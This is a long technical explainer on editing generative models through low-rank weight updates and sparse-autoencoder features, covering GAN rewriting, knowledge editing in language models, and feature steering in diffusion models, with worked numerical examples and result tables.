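The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to k₂, since 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. To change the value for text from 3 to 7, Λ has to be 4, and the new weights are (3, 2) + 4 × (1, −1) = (7, −2).

It may seem more natural to add a multiple of k₁ itself, as in the simple sum for keys at right angles. That would give the weights (3, 2) + 4 × (1, 0) = (7, 2). The two updates compare as follows:

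| Weights | Value for text | Value for wall |
|---|---|---|
| before, (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |
| update along C⁻¹k₁, (7, −2) | 7 | 5 |
| update along k₁, (7, 2) | 7 | 9 |

Both updates give text its new value, but the update along k₁ also changes the wall because both keys have a 1 in the first channel. Text differs from wall in that the first channel is active without the second, and multiplying by C⁻¹ isolates this difference.

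### More keys than dimensions

With two independent keys in two dimensions, the weights can always be changed in a direction that alters the output for one key and not the other. This is no longer possible if the layer also stores a third key, k₃ = (0, 1), for sky. C then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and C⁻¹k₁ is (2/3, −1/3), which is not at right angles to either of the other keys. Raising the output for text by 4 along this direction means adding (4, −2) to the weights, which also raises the output for the wall by 2 and lowers the output for the sky by 2.

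The formula still finds the best compromise, with the squares of the two unwanted changes adding up to 4 + 4 = 8. Adding (4, 0), the update along k₁, would leave the sky unchanged but change the wall by 4, so the sum would be 4² = 16.

Generators are always in this situation. A single 32×32 featuremap supplies 1,024 keys, and each key has at most a few hundred numbers, so C summarizes far more keys than an update could avoid. The compromise depends on how common each key is. If the wall key occurred 100 times for every sky key, the best update would be about (4, −3.96), which would change the wall by 0.04 and the sky by 3.96. An edit can therefore damage something rare while leaving ordinary scenes almost intact, and the damage would barely change an average over many images.

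A matrix can hold more key-value pairs if its outputs can be less accurate. If each key has 512 numbers, the matrix can map at most 512 keys exactly to arbitrary values. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) calculates the noise when the matrix is a plain sum of the terms vᵢkᵢᵀ and the keys are random. The noise grows in proportion to the number of pairs and shrinks as the keys get longer, so for reliable recall each key needs about as many numbers as there are pairs.

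The limit is much higher if an output only has to match the right value better than it matches any other value on a fixed list. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved that a large d × d matrix can store n random pairs in this sense if d² is above 2n log n, and that no matrix can if d² is below it. For 512 dimensions, this formula gives about 13,800 pairs.

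The logarithm arises because the right value must outscore every wrong one. With suitable scaling, the right value scores about 1, while the scores of the wrong values scatter around zero with a spread of √n/d. The highest of n such scores is about √(2 log n) times the spread, and setting this equal to 1 gives the limit. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same limit through a simplified problem in which every key has its own list of wrong values. They found that the best matrix raises each correct score to just above the highest wrong score for that key. With a plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, so some fall below the highest wrong score while others exceed it by more than they need to.

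A generator's keys are far from random, and its later layers don't choose from a list. They can draw the same thing without exact recall, as long as the features are close enough to the right ones. The theory doesn't give the number of rules a church generator stores, but it shows that a layer with 512 input channels could hold many more than 512 usable associations.

### Nonlinear layers

Besides computing Wk, a real layer adds constants, shrinks negative results and, in StyleGAN2, applies styles and rescales the weights. The formula for Λ no longer works, because the target is now the output of the whole layer, f(k*; W).

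Bau and colleagues keep the direction d = C⁻¹k* and find Λ by gradient descent:

minimize ‖v* − f(k*; W₀ + Λdᵀ)‖

For the layer above, this means adjusting 2,304 numbers instead of 1,179,648. This limit matters because the researchers have only a few examples of the change they want. If all the weights can change, a generator can reproduce those examples without learning a rule that applies to other pictures.

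The researchers can also use projected gradient descent, which lets all the layer's weights change but regularly removes any part of the change that isn't in the allowed direction, d. If one row of weights has changed by (3, 1) and d is (1, −1), the projection keeps (1, −1), the part of the change along d, and discards the remaining (2, 2). In other edits of the church generator, the researchers took 2,001 steps and applied the projection after every ten.

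Fixing the direction still makes sense in a nonlinear layer. If dᵀk is zero, Wk stays the same, and so does anything the layer computes from it. StyleGAN2's rescaling may be an exception because it divides the weights by their combined size. The edit changes that size, so even an unrelated key could get a slightly stronger or weaker output.

### Finding one direction from several examples

Watermark text covers many locations and looks different in each picture, so no single key represents it. Bau and colleagues reduce the many keys from the ten marked images to one direction.

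They multiply each key by C^(−1/2), which rescales the space so that ordinary keys vary equally in every direction. They then find the direction q along which the rescaled text keys are largest overall. This q is the eigenvector of K′K′ᵀ with the largest eigenvalue, where the columns of K′ are the rescaled text keys. They convert q back with d = C^(−1/2)q. If there is only one key, d is C⁻¹k* again, apart from its length.

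Suppose two unrelated channels have usual sizes of 10 and 1, and the keys at the text are all close to (10, 3). The first channel's value is larger, but normal for that channel. Rescaling turns the key into (1, 3), and d is proportional to (0.1, 3), so the edit depends almost entirely on the second channel.

The unit scores used for the ablation come from the same calculation, restricted to one channel at a time. In this example, the two units would score 1 and 9. A rewriting direction, by contrast, can combine all 512 channels, with positive and negative weights.

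One direction may be too few for a change that involves several distinct keys. The researchers can then keep the S largest eigenvectors and collect the resulting directions in a matrix D:

W₁ = W₀ + ΛDᵀ

Λ now has S columns, and the update has rank at most S. More directions allow a more complicated change, but they also affect more of the unrelated keys. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) also uses a low-rank update. A user warps a handful of a model's pictures, and the update applies that change of shape to the whole model.

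### Choosing a layer

The memory view assumes that the key at one location determines what the generator draws there. This assumption fails if the later layers draw a dome only by combining features from several neighbouring locations, because then no single key represents the dome.

To see where the assumption holds, Bau and colleagues used the isolated feature-map patches described in the section on doors. They measured the FID between the images these patches produce and same-sized crops of complete images. A low FID means that a patch produces much the same image without its surroundings.

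By this test, featuremap layers 6 to 11 are the most suitable in StyleGAN2. StyleGAN2's first featuremap is the constant input, so its seventh convolutional layer produces the eighth featuremap. The researchers edited this convolutional layer to change the church generator's domes.

The test narrows the choice of layers but doesn't identify the one that controls a particular object. It averages over patches of every kind, and a layer where most patches are independent could still draw text by combining neighbouring patches. A more direct method is to run the optimization at each layer and keep the layer whose result is closest to the target, as the researchers did for a different edit.

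### Ablation and rewriting compared

For the watermark edit, the direction came from the ten images with marked text. The target came from the earlier ablation. Bau and colleagues took one picture in which zeroing 30 units had successfully removed the watermark, and optimized the update to reproduce that result. They then counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

| Generator | Middle | Bottom |
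|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

The update removed every watermark, including the bottom text that ablation had missed. Judging by the example pictures, it also changed the churches less than ablation did. The researchers had expected the update only to approximate the ablation that supplied its target.

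Setting a unit to zero has the same effect on the next layer as setting the unit's column of W to zero, which is a rank-one update along that unit's axis. Ablating 30 units is therefore a rank-30 update in which each direction is fixed to a unit's axis and each Λ is fixed to cancel that unit's column.

The two-key example shows why zeroing units can do more damage. Zeroing the first unit changes the weights from (3, 2) to (0, 2). This lowers the value for text from 3 to 0, but also lowers the value for the wall from 5 to 2, because the wall uses the same unit. Changing the weights along the direction (1, −1) affects only the text. If the watermark units in StyleGAN2 also help to draw buildings, this would explain why zeroing 60 of them distorted the scene.

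The bottom text probably disappeared because the direction d came from text in both positions. The target was a single picture, so it can't explain the disappearance. If the keys for middle and bottom text both have a large component along d, the same Λ will act on both. This would mean the generator represents the two kinds of text in much the same way at that layer, although the researchers didn't measure how similar the keys are.

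The counts of remaining bottom-text watermarks are small. If the update and the 60-unit ablation worked equally well, there would still be a one in 16 chance that all four remaining watermarks came from the ablation. For the six left by the 30-unit ablation, the chance is one in 64. Finding none in 1,000 images after the update is also compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000. The update's advantage over ablation is therefore clearer in how the churches look than in the watermark counts, but the evidence about the churches comes from example pictures.

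The images were also less varied than the generator can produce, because Bau and colleagues moved each latent vector halfway towards the average in all their StyleGAN2 experiments. This is a common way to improve image quality, but unusual watermarks may be more frequent without it, and the edit might miss some of them.

The comparison also favors rewriting because gradient descent fitted its Λ to a clean picture, while the ablation set the 30 units to zero without any tuning. The experiments on replacement values suggest that zero may not be the best "off" value for these units. It would be fairer to optimize the replacement values for the 30 units too, or to optimize Λ along the axis of the single best watermark unit. If the single-unit version did much worse than the update along d, the improvement would come from combining channels.

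Rewriting depended on ablation here, because ablation supplied the clean picture to imitate. Rewriting doesn't always need ablation, since the researchers' editing tool also lets users copy a target from another generated picture. Watermarks are only one concept in one model, and they may be unusually easy to remove. Text looks unlike anything else in a church photograph, so its keys are probably easy to separate from the others. MIT News reports that some other rules seemed impossible to edit and that some of the changes the researchers tried didn't work.

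### Written words and stored facts

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) report a similar result for text in an image classifier in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, can mistake a household object for an iPod if someone attaches a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. They used the same kind of rank-one update so that the keys for the written word retrieve the values of a blank area.

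The edit needed only one example, either a photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with the typed word pasted onto it. Either example corrected all the errors in the test. Ordinary training on the same example also corrected many of them, but it made the model worse at other things, such as recognizing real iPods.

The researchers measured side effects more directly for another edit, which made a different classifier treat snowy roads as ordinary roads. Of 246 test images that contained snow, the classifier labeled 92.27% correctly before the edit and 91.05% afterwards, a loss of three images. The watermark test lacks this kind of check on the images the edit was most likely to harm.

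Meng and colleagues applied the update to facts in GPT language models, for example to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. They edited a layer that is a plain matrix multiplication, so the formula for Λ works without gradient descent. They estimated C from Wikipedia text. On a standard test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of one layer reached 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues claim their method is better at making the new fact carry over to other wordings without spreading to unrelated subjects.

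Researchers still use this view of a layer to edit language models, and related formulas can edit text-to-image models. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) gives two successors to the original update. The first, MEMIT, inserts many pairs at once:

ΔW = RKₙᵀ(λC + KₙKₙᵀ)⁻¹

Here Kₙ contains the new keys, R is the difference between their desired and current values, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old pairs. For a single new key, the update has the same direction as before, C⁻¹k*, but is smaller. In the two-key example, setting λ to 1 would make half of the requested change, raising the value for text from 3 to 5 instead of 7.

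AlphaEdit, the second, restricts the update to directions at right angles to all the old keys. If the wall were the only old key, the only such direction would be (1, −1), the same as in the original update. If the wall and sky were both old keys, there would be no such direction, because they span both dimensions. An update can protect the old keys exactly only if they don't span the whole space.

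## Rewriting a generator to draw spires, hats and reversed reflections

The watermark edit used a picture that ablation had already cleaned as its target. Adding something new requires another way to specify the target, so Bau and colleagues built a tool that lets a user assemble one from parts of other generated pictures. They used the tool to put hats on horses and turn church domes into trees, and a similar method to reverse the effect of windows on the light in a kitchen.

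### Copy, paste and context

The user copies an object by brushing over it in a generated picture. The program saves the features that the chosen layer outputs in that area, rather than the pixels, and these become the new value v\*. The user then pastes the object into a second picture, and the layer's input features at that spot become the key k\*. The key and value give one example of the new rule.

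In the last step, context, the user sets how far the rule extends by marking a few places in other pictures where the same change should happen. The program computes the update direction d from the keys at those places, as in the watermark edit. Applying one rule to a StyleGAN2 takes about eight seconds.

In one example, the user copies a rider's helmet, pastes it onto a horse's head and marks the heads of four other horses. The rewritten generator then draws hats on horses of many shapes, sizes and poses. Bau and colleagues report that no horse wears a hat in the training photographs or in the original generator's pictures. There could be a few exceptions, since the dataset has about two million horse photographs, but the edit clearly did more than increase how often the generator draws something already common.

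The before-and-after pairs are the 12 pictures, out of 1,000, that match the direction d most closely, so they show the edit where it should work best. The researchers don't report how many horses received a hat. The generator could already draw the hat on riders, and users can't copy an object that it never draws.

Forcing door units on in the sky had no visible effect, but rewriting put a hat on a horse, where the generator had never drawn one. Pasting copies every channel of the layer's output, while the door experiment forced on only 20 of 512 units. That difference can't fully explain the results, because Bau found doors in the sky difficult to produce even with rewriting. It may also be that a horse's head is more like a rider's head than the sky is like a wall.

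Bau and colleagues also lengthened horses' tails, removed earrings, gave children bushy eyebrows, and replaced the central windows of churches with blank or differently decorated walls. A rank-ten update removed trees in front of churches, but the generator could still draw trees beside them.

A rank-three update removed most of the glasses and recovered most of the face, but it left the side parts of some frames and the distortion caused by the lenses. The keys at the distorted edge of a cheek may be closer to those for ordinary skin than to those for glasses, in which case the update would have little effect there. Marking these places as context might help.

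### Spires, trees and smiles

Bau and colleagues measured each of three edits on 10,000 generated images. Two replaced church domes, one with pointed spires and the other with trees. The third replaced closed lips with an open-mouthed smile.

For comparison, they fine-tuned all the generator's weights by training them further on the edited examples. They also trained a single layer without limiting the direction of the change. In a third comparison, they left the generator unchanged and copied the new pixels into each image, using a program that finds matching points in two pictures.

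For churches, the table gives the share of dome pixels that changed to the intended class, according to a segmentation network. For faces, it gives the share that a classifier labeled as smiling. LPIPS measures unwanted changes in the rest of the image.

| Method | Spires | LPIPS | Trees | LPIPS | Smiles | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 | 84.37% | 0.04 |
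| Rewriting, optimizing Λ directly | 80.03% | 0.10 | 59.43% | 0.13 | 87.44% | 0.14 |
| Rewriting, direction from one image | 90.14% | 0.04 | 39.72% | 0.03 | 82.12% | 0.05 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 | 90.94% | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 | 85.78% | 0.40 |
| Copying pixels | 69.99% | 0.08 | 46.44% | 0.09 | 94.81% | 0.32 |

Projected gradient descent (first row) changed more than twice as many dome pixels to spires as fine-tuning did, with very little effect on the rest of the picture. Restricting the change to one layer isn't enough to get this result. When that layer could change in any direction, the edit still replaced most of the domes, but LPIPS elsewhere rose from 0.02 to 0.29.

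Trees were harder to add. Optimizing Λ directly replaced more of the domes than the main version did, but caused about four times as much unwanted change. The extra context images helped more with trees than with spires, raising the share from 39.72% to 48.65%.

Most of the alternatives produced more smiles than rewriting did. The original generator produced smiles in 78.37% of images. Rewriting added only 6 percentage points, equivalent to 28% of the faces that weren't smiling, while copying pixels added 16.44 points, or 76%. The count may understate both effects, because the classifier probably also detects closed-lipped smiles, and changing one to an open smile wouldn't raise the total.

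The additional smiles came with much worse pictures. People judged fine-tuned faces more realistic than rewritten ones only 8.7% of the time. They preferred unaltered faces to rewritten ones 50.9% of the time, about what chance would produce.

The spire edit made the church look somewhat less realistic, since people preferred the unaltered church 63.8% of the time. They also slightly preferred the version made by optimizing Λ directly (53.7%). The researchers left out the tree edit because a tree growing from a tower is meant to look unrealistic.

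The 92.03% figure counts pixels that change from "dome" to "building", so a plain roof would count as well as a spire. The example pictures show pointed spires, but people would have to check a larger sample to find out how often the new shape is right.

### Reversing the light from a window

Adding windows to a kitchen in a Progressive GAN can brighten shiny tabletops. Bau and colleagues tried to reverse this effect with a rank-one update. They swapped the targets in the 15 pairs of kitchens described earlier, so that the marked reflections should be dark with a window and bright without one.

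In the earlier edits, the direction came from keys the user had marked, but here the researchers optimized the direction along with Λ. Every ten steps, the program reduced the weight change to rank one. The researchers tried this at each layer and kept the edit at layer 6, where the result came closest to the targets. In the edited generator, adding windows dims the tabletop and removing them brightens it.

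This shows that changing one layer along one direction can reverse a relation between objects some distance apart. The input to layer 6 must already differ with and without the window in a way the update can use. The keys at the tabletop may already depend on the window, or the update may alter the features near the window and later layers may carry that change to the table. Comparing dᵀk at the tabletops with and without windows would help distinguish these two explanations.

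The experiment doesn't show that layer 6 stored the original relation. Suppose a window normally makes a tabletop 10 units brighter. An update that subtracts 20 units whenever there is a window would leave the tabletop 10 units darker, even if the original 10 units came from different weights.

Choosing layer 6 because it had the lowest loss doesn't settle this either. Some layer had to have the lowest loss, and the researchers don't report how close the others were. If several layers worked almost as well, the choice would mean little.

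The evidence for this result also consists of example pictures. A rank-one update of this layer has about 5,100 adjustable numbers, which is a lot to fit with 15 pairs of images. Measuring the tabletops in a large sample of new kitchens would show how reliably the reversed relation holds.

### Warping shapes

Copying can't give cats rabbit ears if no generated cat has them. Wang and colleagues therefore let a user drag points on a generated picture to stretch or bend parts of it. They then change the generator's weights so that it reproduces about ten of these warped pictures. They had first tried searching for a latent vector that would produce the warped picture, but for a cat with drastically enlarged eyes, the search only made the eyes slightly bigger.

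Ten pictures are so few that the generator can fit them without applying the new shape to other images. To get more examples, the researchers use the division of work between StyleGAN's layers. They keep the early layers' styles, which determine the shape of the cat, and give the later layers random styles, which change its colour and texture. The same warp fits all the resulting cats. The training minimizes the average of:

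LPIPS(G′(z, z_t), T(G(z, z_t)))

Here G is the original generator, G′ is the edited one, and T is the user's warp. The vector z sets the shape, and z_t sets the random colours and textures.

They tested eight warps on StyleGAN3 models of cats, horses and houses. The table gives LPIPS in the warped area of new pictures, so lower is better:

| Method | Cats | Horses | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues' method, rank 50 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
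| All weights, without style mixing | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| One layer, rank 50, without style mixing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| One layer, rank 50, with style mixing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All weights, with style mixing | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The earlier method failed to change the shapes because, according to Wang and colleagues, it was designed for copying and pasting. Without style mixing, a low-rank change to one layer worked better than changing all the weights, as it had in the 2020 experiments, but with style mixing, changing all the weights worked slightly better. A low-rank update is therefore only one way to prevent overfitting, and fine-tuning might have done better on domes and smiles if it had been given more varied examples.

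Low-rank updates still save space, since each one needs about 0.6 MB, compared with 60 MB for a full set of weights. Users can also combine edits by adding their weight changes, for example to give cats both a new face shape and new eyes. But the rank can't be too low, since updates of rank 1 and 5 failed to produce sharp changes to cats' ears.

The edited generator didn't produce some warps, such as one where the examples showed a cat with only its left ear warped. When the researchers hid the right half of each picture during training, both ears changed, even though no right ear was visible in the examples. They suggest that the generator is biased towards symmetry. The result also fits the memory view, because if both ears have similar keys, a change to one will affect the other.

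In houses, only a few windows took on a new hourglass shape. A star-shaped sticker appeared in the right place on cats' foreheads, but it was blurry. The hats on horses probably came out better because the generator could already draw hats.

### Teaching a classifier about snow and wooden wheels

Santurkar and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers, including in the edit that made CLIP ignore the word "iPod". To help a classifier recognize vehicles on snowy roads, they took one picture of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They took the keys from the snowy version and the values from the original, so the edited layer treats snow on a road more like asphalt. This reduced errors on photographs of several other kinds of vehicle, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help.

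They then built a larger test by changing the texture of objects in existing photographs, for example by making wheels look wooden. They edited the classifier with examples from one class, such as cars, and tested it on others, such as scooters. With three examples, editing often reduced errors on the other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors on the class in the examples, but on the other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed.

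This may be because fine-tuning uses class labels. If all the examples are cars, a classifier can become more accurate on them by predicting "car" more often, without learning anything about wooden wheels. The rewriting method matches features and doesn't use the labels.

### Whether a successful edit shows where something is stored

Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts in language models before editing them. Their method, causal tracing, first adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores parts of the computation to see which ones bring the answer back. Early in recall, the most important parts were in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name.

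They edited facts there with the same rank-one update that Bau and colleagues had used. In a test with deliberately false statements, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 96.4% of rephrased prompts, compared with 87.9% after fine-tuning. For similar subjects, whose facts should not change, the right answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 40.4% after fine-tuning and 78.1% before any edit. The method changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, changing the location of the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark the model names when asked about Seattle.

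Edits worked best, on average, near the places causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

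Part of the reason is that edits succeeded with average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, but it also means that editing a layer can override a fact even when tracing doesn't locate the fact there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with edits that make a language model more truthful. They compared 16 selected attention heads, components that move information between words, with random sets of 16. The selected heads worked much better with a simple edit, but the random heads worked about as well when they optimized the edit. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and editing any one of five of them was as effective as fine-tuning the whole model.

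The reflection edit was also optimized, so its success is similarly weak evidence about where the relation is stored. But everything in a Progressive GAN has to pass through layer 6, whereas information in a transformer can bypass a layer through shortcuts. Repeating the reflection edit at every layer and reporting all the losses would show whether a generator's relations are equally easy to override from many layers.

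An edit may also leave the original information in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many edited facts depend on. In GPT-2 XL, setting the same 10% of the edited layer's weights to zero made the model rank the original fact above the edited one again in 82% of new cases. They conclude that the edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. The edited kitchen generator could likewise still contain the information for its original reflections.

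Locating facts can still be useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits last longer when they target the components that look up a fact, instead of the later ones that causal tracing tends to find. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the layers found by tracing closely matched the best layers to edit in LLaDA, but how closely they matched varied between models. The researchers therefore chose layers by testing edits directly, as Bau and colleagues had done for the reflections.

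## Switching features on and off in diffusion models

Researchers have repeated many of the GAN experiments on diffusion models, raising or lowering an internal value to see how the picture changes. But a diffusion model usually runs its network many times to make one picture, and it takes a text prompt, so an edit can fail for reasons that don't arise in a GAN.

### Many passes and a text prompt

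A diffusion model uses the same network at every denoising step. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, often takes 50 steps. A feature may help determine where an object goes at the first step but only alter its texture at the last, so experimenters have to choose which steps to switch it on at.

The prompt enters the model through cross-attention. A text encoder converts it into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. At each location of a feature map, a cross-attention layer calculates how relevant each word is and adds a mixture of the vectors, weighted by relevance. If the prompt mentions a dog, that information is available at every location and every step, including locations where a researcher has just removed the dog.

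Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the featuremap to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Skip connections copy featuremaps from the shrinking half directly to the enlarging half, so some information bypasses the coarsest layers. This can't happen in a Progressive GAN.

Most models also use classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

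estimate = e + w × (p − e)

Here p is the network's output with the prompt, e is its output with the empty prompt, and w is often about 7.5.

An early study, *Cones* (2023), looked for "concept neurons" in diffusion models. These were small groups of weights in the attention layers, each tied to a particular subject. Setting a group to zero made the model draw that subject, the opposite of the effect in GANs, where zeroing tree units removes trees. Most later researchers have used features from sparse autoencoders instead.

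### Why researchers use features instead of units

A layer with 1,280 channels can represent more than 1,280 concepts if each concept corresponds to a pattern across many channels. This is called superposition. Each channel is then part of several unrelated patterns, so no single label fits it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few such patterns. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, use this version:

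s = ReLU(TopK(E(h − b) + a))

h′ = Fs + b

Here h is the list of activations at one location, E and F are matrices of learned weights, and a and b are learned constants. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The columns of F are the features f₁, f₂ and so on, so the second equation means:

h′ = b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, with at most k terms that aren't zero

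Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖h − h′‖². An extra loss term trains dead features, which have stopped activating. The SAE trains without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

Suppose a layer has two channels and an SAE has learned three features: fur (1, 0), metal (0, 1) and grass (0.6, 0.8). At a location with activations (3, 4), both channels are active, which suggests a mixture of fur and metal. If the encoder multiplies the activations by each feature, the scores are 3 for fur, 4 for metal and 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for grass. With k set to 1, the SAE describes the location as 5 × grass, which reproduces (3, 4) exactly.

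### What adding a feature does to the activations

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a fast model that makes a picture in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention. Each block calculates an update ΔD and adds it to its input. The researchers trained the SAEs on these updates, and they switch a feature f on or off with:

ΔD′ = ΔD + A × f

The strength A can differ between locations. It is zero outside the edited area, positive to add the feature and negative to subtract it. In the example above, adding 2 × grass changes (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). Every channel changes in proportion to the feature, whereas the door experiment overwrote only 20 channels.

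The researchers added the feature to the original update. They could instead have changed s and replaced the update with the SAE's reconstruction, but that would have introduced the SAE's errors into the picture.

They also scale a feature in proportion to its current value:

ΔD′ = ΔD + β × s × f

Setting β to −1 would remove the amount that the SAE measures. Some examples use −6, which leaves the feature at −5 times its original value. If this removes a string of lights from a party scene, the feature clearly affects the lights, but the result may differ from a scene where the feature is absent. Setting GAN units to zero raised a milder form of the same problem.

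Guidance complicates these edits because it runs the network both with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Surkov and colleagues tried to add a tiger texture in SDXL, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo derives. Adding the feature in both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it only in the run with the prompt. Adding it in that run and subtracting it in the other worked best.

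The guidance formula explains the order of these results. If an edit shifts the network's output by d in both runs, the difference p − e stays the same, so the final estimate shifts by only d. If the edit shifts p alone by d, the estimate shifts by wd, or 7.5d. If it shifts p by d and e by −d, the estimate shifts by (2w − 1)d, or 14d. These figures are approximate because later layers won't respond exactly in proportion to the edit.

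### Transferring features between pictures in SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs on the four blocks that had the largest effect on pictures when ablated. They ran the model on 1.5 million captions, for one step each. Every block has a 16×16 grid with 1,280 channels, so this gave 384 million lists of activations per block. Each SAE has 5,120 features, four times the number of channels.

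To check how specific the features are, the researchers took ten images in which a feature was strongly active and used CLIP to measure how similar they were. They did the same for the blocks' neurons, which are the units inside the transformer layers:

| Block | Apparent role | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | local details | 0.74 | 0.67 |
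| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57, and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. The features were more specific than neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0.

The main experiment transfers features between two pictures. The model generates both from the same noise, using prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig". A segmentation network marks the animal in each picture. The researchers rank the features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in the pig than in the bunny. They then run the bunny prompt again, adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features. Transferring some of the features produces an animal with traits of both.

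They tested nine kinds of edit on 296 pairs of prompts, comparing the transfer of SAE features with the transfer of neurons and of the whole update from the marked area. A good edit has a high CLIP similarity to the new prompt and a low LPIPS distance from the original picture. SAE features gave the best balance of the two for every kind of edit except deleting an object.

Transferring the whole update also worked very well and needs no SAE. As the researchers transferred more features, the results approached those of this simpler method, apart from reconstruction errors. The main advantage of an SAE here is that an editor can transfer only some features.

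When they tried to delete an object, it often reappeared somewhere else. With a prompt describing a lion at a table with a laptop, for example, subtracting the laptop's features moves the laptop. This may be because the edit covers only the laptop's original area, while the prompt still specifies a laptop and cross-attention supplies that information everywhere. The tree experiment avoided both problems because Bau and colleagues zeroed the tree units over the whole image and no prompt specified trees. Subtracting the laptop features at every location would help test this explanation.

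How well a new feature fits its surroundings depends on the block. Features in up.0.0 can add local details, such as ears, if the context is relevant, but Surkov and colleagues think they often need support from features in other blocks. With an empty prompt, up.0.0 features produce only abstract pictures. The GAN doors also depended on context, appearing on buildings but not in the sky.

Composition features need less support from the prompt and other features. The researchers had a vision-language model caption each feature in down.2.1, then generated images from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on in the block. These images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the captions, compared with 0.21 for images where the feature was naturally active and 0.12 for random images. So these features can often produce what they represent without any text describing it.

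The transfer experiment can't show what happens when an object is out of place, because the paired prompts nearly always provide a suitable context. A test more like the door experiment would add one object's feature at each of the 256 locations in thousands of pictures, then count how often this succeeded on walls, grass and sky.

### Layout first, style later

SDXL Turbo takes too few steps to show much about how features change during generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. They collected activations from three blocks near the middle of the U-Net at the first, middle and last steps, using 200,000 captions. They trained a separate SAE with 5,120 features for each combination of block and step.

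Their labelling method resembles dissection. They generated images from 40,000 captions and used other networks to name and outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the IoU between the feature's active region and the object was above 0.5. This cut-off isn't comparable with the 0.05 in *GAN Dissection* because the rules for choosing the active region differ.

The researchers then used the labelled features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear in the finished picture. At the first step, when the model's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognizable, features from the coarsest block predicted the objects' regions with an average IoU of about 0.26. The predictions improved until about the middle step and then levelled off. They may have stopped improving partly because the outlines used for scoring were often less accurate than the predictions.

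To see whether these features control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. If C is the set of features labelled with the object, the edit is:

in the chosen quarter: Δ′ = Δ + β × Σ f_c

everywhere else: Δ′ = Δ − Σ f_c

Here Δ is the block's update, the sums cover all features in C, and the strength β is scaled by the size of the SAE's output at each location. The second line, which the researchers present as setting the features to zero, does so only if each feature's value was exactly 1.

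They tested ten objects, including dogs, books and apples, in all four quarters of the picture. A separate segmentation network located the centre of the object in each result. To change style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, over the whole picture, and tested three styles on 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the words associated with the feature.

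| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | LPIPS after style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time, so features control layout well at the early stage and hardly at all later. Chen and colleagues had found the same pattern with linear classifiers. Layout is easiest to read at late steps but also hardest to change. By then, the partly finished picture that enters the network already shows where everything is.

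Style edits worked best at the middle stage, where they changed the look of the picture but kept its layout. At the early stage they mostly rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style, and at the final stage they altered only fine textures. The success rates understate these failures because any small increase in similarity counts as a success, so a meaningless change might succeed about half the time. The average increase in similarity was 0.021 at the middle stage but only 0.006 or 0.007 at the others.

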